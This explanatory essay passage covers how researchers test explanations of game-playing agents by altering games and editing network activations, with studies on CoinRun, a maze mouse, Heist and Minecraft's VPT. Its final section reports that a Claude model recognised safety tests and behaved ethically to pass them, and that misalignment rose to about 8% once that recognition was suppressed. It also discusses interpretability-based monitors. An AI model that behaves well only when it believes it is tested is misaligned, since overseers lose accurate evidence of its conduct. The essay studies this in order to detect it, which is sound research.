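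The objection is stronger when a change removes information the agent needs or produces an image unlike anything it has seen, as hiding the opponent in Pong may do. Researchers can check whether an altered game is still playable by giving it to another player with the same information, as Blüml and colleagues did with people. They can also build a second agent with the same network, training it with power pellets in varied places. If it handles moved pellets well, the game is playable and the network is capable of the task, so the first agent's failure comes from what it learned.

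### Cases that nobody tests

No test can cover every state of Ms. Pac-Man. Even a maze with 100 corridor squares has 100 million ways to place four distinct ghosts, before counting the player's position or which dots remain. Random trials can therefore support at most a claim about the agent's failure rate over a stated range, not a claim that it never fails.

Within that range, the researchers don't need to test every state, because they can use a random sample to bound the failure rate no matter how many states there are. Random sampling is bad at finding rare failures, so it makes sense to search for those separately, for example by moving ghosts a little at a time towards positions where the agent's choice becomes less certain. Failures found this way can refute a claim that the agent never fails, but they should not be included in the estimate of the failure rate, because they were not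 sampled at random.

The people who choose the range may overlook the feature that matters. In CoinRun, for example, the coin's position never varied across the original levels. It helps if someone who did not train the agent chooses some of the changes and keeps them secret until the test. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may overfit even to HackAtari's variations as the benchmark becomes popular, and a published list of power pellet tests would carry the same risk.

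## Testing an explanation by changing the network

Testing an agent in altered games shows what it does only in the states researchers try. If they also knew how the network chooses moves, they could predict what the agent would do in other states. An explanation of how the network chooses moves can be wrong, but researchers can test it by editing the network. They predict how a particular edit would change the agent's play if the explanation were true, then make the edit and check whether the agent plays as predicted.

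*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse-engineering of a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. It treats successful prediction as the test of understanding. By this test, the claim "this part detects power pellets" is only a hypothesis until someone has used it to make a correct prediction that could have been wrong.

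An edit can change the weights or the activations, which are the numbers the network computes from each frame. Most of the studies below edit channels, also called feature maps, which learned filters produce.

### Deleting a signal and moving it

Recall the imaginary agents A and B, whose heatmaps were identical. Suppose that both networks contain a signal marking the pellet's position, and that the pellet is on the left. Two edits would have these effects:

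| Agent | No edit | Signal deleted | Signal moved to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: towards the pellet | Left, 71% | Each move, 25% | Right, 71% |
| B: left if any pellet is visible | Left, 71% | Each move, 25% | Left, 71% |

Deleting the signal confirms that both agents depend on the pellet but does not distinguish between them. Moving the signal does distinguish them, because only A follows it. Neither edit would show whether A goes to a power pellet to make ghosts edible or just to eat the pellet. To find out, a researcher would have to edit the network's representation of the ghosts.

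### Blinding a CoinRun agent to its hazards

In 2020, researchers used deletion to test an explanation of a CoinRun agent. This agent has no memory and sees one image of 64 by 64 pixels at a time. Only the coin earns a reward, so the agent's value estimate is roughly the probability that it will finish the level.

The researchers began with a more informative kind of heatmap. They used integrated gradients to divide the value estimate among the activations in the third of the network's five layers of filters, rather than among the pixels. They grouped channels that tended to contribute to the estimate together, gave each group a colour, and labelled it by looking at the images that activated it most. The labels included buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left.

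These maps suggested explanations for some odd changes in the value estimate. Once, it jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network apparently mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the player's crouching figure resembled a buzzsaw. But the group had picked these examples by hand, and the labels were their own interpretation of the images.

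To test the labels, they edited the weights. If v lists how strongly each channel contributes to the buzzsaw group, the edit multiplies the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

Since Pv = 0, the next layer no longer receives anything in the direction of v, while everything perpendicular to v passes through unchanged. If the label is right, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. The group made a similar edit for enemies moving left and tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The percentages of levels failed, by cause, were:

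| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Buzzsaw failures rose 34-fold after the first edit, while the other failures did not rise. General damage to the network would have increased every type of failure. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can change direction.

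The edit removed only part of the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws. When the group instead kept the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the agent failed on 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit therefore caused only about 39% of the extra failures that complete blindness to buzzsaws would cause. Repeated editing could raise this share to only about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

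The group did not delete the coin signal. The result would have been harder to interpret, because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. The group points out that a network that should raise its value estimate by 2% there could attribute 1% to each, or 3% to the coin and −1% to the wall, with much the same result. A bright coin in a value map therefore doesn't show that the agent is pursuing the coin.

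### Varied training and readable networks

The group found object detectors only in agents trained on many levels. This led them to propose a "diversity hypothesis", which holds that a network tends to develop features people can interpret if, and only if, its training varies enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the interpretable features they found in the network were object detectors.

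They trained two networks on each of several numbers of levels, and two researchers rated eight features of each. The averages for some of these were:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one rater accepted 52.5% of the features and the other accepted 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The group calls the hypothesis "highly unproven".

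If it is right, an agent trained on Ms. Pac-Man's four mazes will be hard to explain by examining its network. Such explanations would then be easiest to get for agents that generalise well, which need checking least.

Training data is unlikely to be the only factor in how interpretable a network is. The CoinRun group thought that, of their design choices, using 5 layers of filters instead of 12 mattered most, because it gathered the object detectors in one layer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes an image classifier whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. After changes to the architecture, with the same training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. So a network that nobody can interpret has not necessarily memorised its training levels.

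### Steering a mouse through a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested an explanation by moving a signal within the agent's network. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent, for their work on goal misgeneralisation, to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When it is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

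The network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations at its halfway point. The researchers picked 11 of them by eye because their high values followed the cheese around the maze. If these channels carry only the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from another maze should not change the agent's move as long as the cheese is in the same place in both. The researchers tried this in 200 mazes, at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. Replacing the activations changed the most likely move in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, but they also carry something else.

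Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) got a weaker result from the same kind of test in an earlier post with the same title. Averaged over whole mazes, the mouse's action probabilities changed by 1.26% with the cheese elsewhere and 0.88% with the cheese in the same place. Turner thought this difference was smaller than the explanation implied. The average may hide the effect, because at most squares the mouse has only one sensible way to go.

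Mini and colleagues also set a single activation in one of the channels to +5.5, a value they tuned by hand. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, which agent A would do but agent B would not. The edit worked best for locations near the usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese.

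Another edit used a "cheese vector", the network's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations without cheese, measured with the mouse at the starting square. When Turner and colleagues subtracted this vector throughout a run, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. To check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, they added random numbers of similar size instead. These made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the cheese vector had a more specific effect than a random disturbance.

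It is less clear what the vector represented. If it represented how strongly the agent pursues cheese, adding it should have strengthened the pursuit, but this had almost no effect. The vector worked in other mazes with the cheese in the same place, but usually not when the cheese was elsewhere. Subtracting it probably hides cheese at that one location from the agent.

A commenter on the post had a similar doubt about the single activation and asked why the researchers described the channel as part of the agent's "motivation" rather than as a record of where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple parts like this one. The experiments are compatible with both descriptions.

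The successful edits did not fully explain the agent's goals either. The researchers had expected two goals, the cheese and the top-right corner, and had dismissed as exceptions any mazes that did not fit. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals were richer. For example, the mouse would take a four-square detour for cheese in one maze but not a two-square detour in another where the cheese was farther from the corner. A statistical model based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

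*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) includes saliency maps for a maze agent from the same research. In one maze, the map was bright near the cheese while the mouse moved away from it, towards the corner. Trim and Grayston wondered whether the agent was going to the corner first in order to reach the cheese. But when they started the mouse in the corner, its probability of moving down was about 51%, and its probability of moving left, towards the cheese, was below 10%. This counts against their explanation, although they tested it in only one maze.

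### An agent with several targets

In a 2026 follow-up, a master's student at the University of Cape Town asked whether an agent with several targets has separate channels for each. In the game Heist, the player collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. The agent used the same channels for the three keys and the gem, at different levels of activation.

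In a maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The student could not fully explain why subtracting led to the red key, and warned that an edit like this may work through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses. Steering an agent therefore does not prove that the explanation behind the edit is correct.

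A gentler edit gave better evidence. In ordinary play, strongly negative activations marked the areas that the agent still had to visit, and they faded towards zero as it collected the objects there. When the student set the activations in three arms of a cross-shaped maze to zero, the agent went to the fourth arm every time, whichever objects were in the other three. Zero is within the normal range for these channels, so this result probably reflects how the unedited network works. However, most of the findings come from a single saved version of the network, and the details changed between versions.

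### A villager mistaken for a tree

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied VPT, an agent with 250 million parameters that plays the building game Minecraft. VPT learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then through reinforcement learning on the task of making a diamond pickaxe. Its memory covers only the last 128 frames, or about six seconds.

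They report that VPT mistakes a villager in brown clothes for a tree trunk if the villager stands still under leaves. They looked for this error because they knew that vision networks often rely on incidental features, not because of a heatmap. The villagers they found under leaves ran away when VPT attacked, so the researchers held one in place with four invisible blocks and put leaves and logs above it. VPT punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches, in roughly 30% of episodes.

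The experiment shows that VPT kills the villager, but the claim that it mistakes the villager for a tree is an interpretation. There were real logs above the villager, so VPT may have been trying to reach them. In one recorded episode, it punched the villager for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs. But after one attack it opened its inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree, although the inventory was empty. An image of the filters' responses also showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. The researchers report no kill rate for a villager held still without leaves, or for one in different colours under leaves. These comparisons would show which features trigger the attack.

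VPT also doesn't seem to treat the villager exactly like a tree. Gradient maps, which passed the weight-scrambling test for this network, were slightly brighter on a real tree than on the villager when both were in view. In a preliminary experiment, *Interpretability in Action* blocked any attack unless VPT's probability of attacking was at least 99%. VPT then left the villager alone but still chopped a tree, for which the probability is often above 99.99%. It later got stuck trying to dig through grass, so the threshold that prevented the killing also stopped VPT from completing its task.

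In a 300-frame episode that included the attack, the researchers set each of the 8,192 outputs of the network's attention heads to zero, one at a time, for every frame. Attention heads are the parts of the network that select information from recent frames. This did not test the mistaken identity directly. The edits changed the probability of attacking only when VPT was uncertain, and had no effect when the probability was close to 0% or 100%. An edit that has no effect therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the edited part, because the other parts may be enough to keep the decision the same.

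In another test, they took the difference between VPT's activations in front of a tree and in an empty field, and added three times this difference to its activations. VPT punched at thin air, as they had hoped, but could no longer achieve goals it had managed before. Subtracting the same amount stopped it from punching a tree right in front of it. If they had measured only the punching, the first edit would have looked like a complete success. The CoinRun experiment is more convincing because it also counted failures that the edits were not supposed to cause.

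The researchers compare their work to a biology lab with a single rat. If someone retrained VPT from different random starting weights, the new agent might score just as well yet treat villagers differently.

### Sparse autoencoders on Ms. Pac-Man

In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie trained 24 small DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man and a sparse autoencoder for each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Here, it rebuilt 512 activations from 2,048 features, 50 of which could be active on any frame. Ideally, each feature will match something a person can name. About 70 to 85% of the features never became active. DuPlessie judged several of the others by hand, looking at which frames activated them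 and how they affected the agent's move.

DuPlessie states that most of the agents show human-like strategies, such as "seeking power-ups when in danger". The observer drew almost the same conclusion from the power pellet clip, and both conclusions rest on inspection rather than on changing the network. The agents averaged between 358 and 2,411 points, and even the best often failed to evade ghosts they could easily have avoided. DuPlessie suggests that interpretable features could allow researchers to stop an agent from seeking power-ups when in danger, or to make it always seek them.

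A researcher could test the claim by finding the features that are active when a ghost is near and a power pellet is within reach, and switching them off. If the claim is right, the agent should then pass up power pellets when in danger, but still flee from ghosts and eat ordinary pellets. Switching off other features that are active equally often would show how much of the change comes from damaging the network in general. The ordinary-pellet control from the altered-game test would show whether the features respond to power pellets in particular.

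### The tools at the end of 2026

Much recent work on looking inside networks concerns language models, and its aims have become more modest. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now prioritises work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting problems that a model's written reasoning does not reveal. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

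*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool. One language model describes a set of activations in words, and another rebuilds the activations from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent description can mislead in the same way as a clear heatmap. The researchers check their case studies with independent methods.

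Editing a network can also reveal a problem with a behavioural test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. That figure is less reliable if the edit changed more than this recognition, and a similar edit to VPT unintentionally disrupted other abilities.
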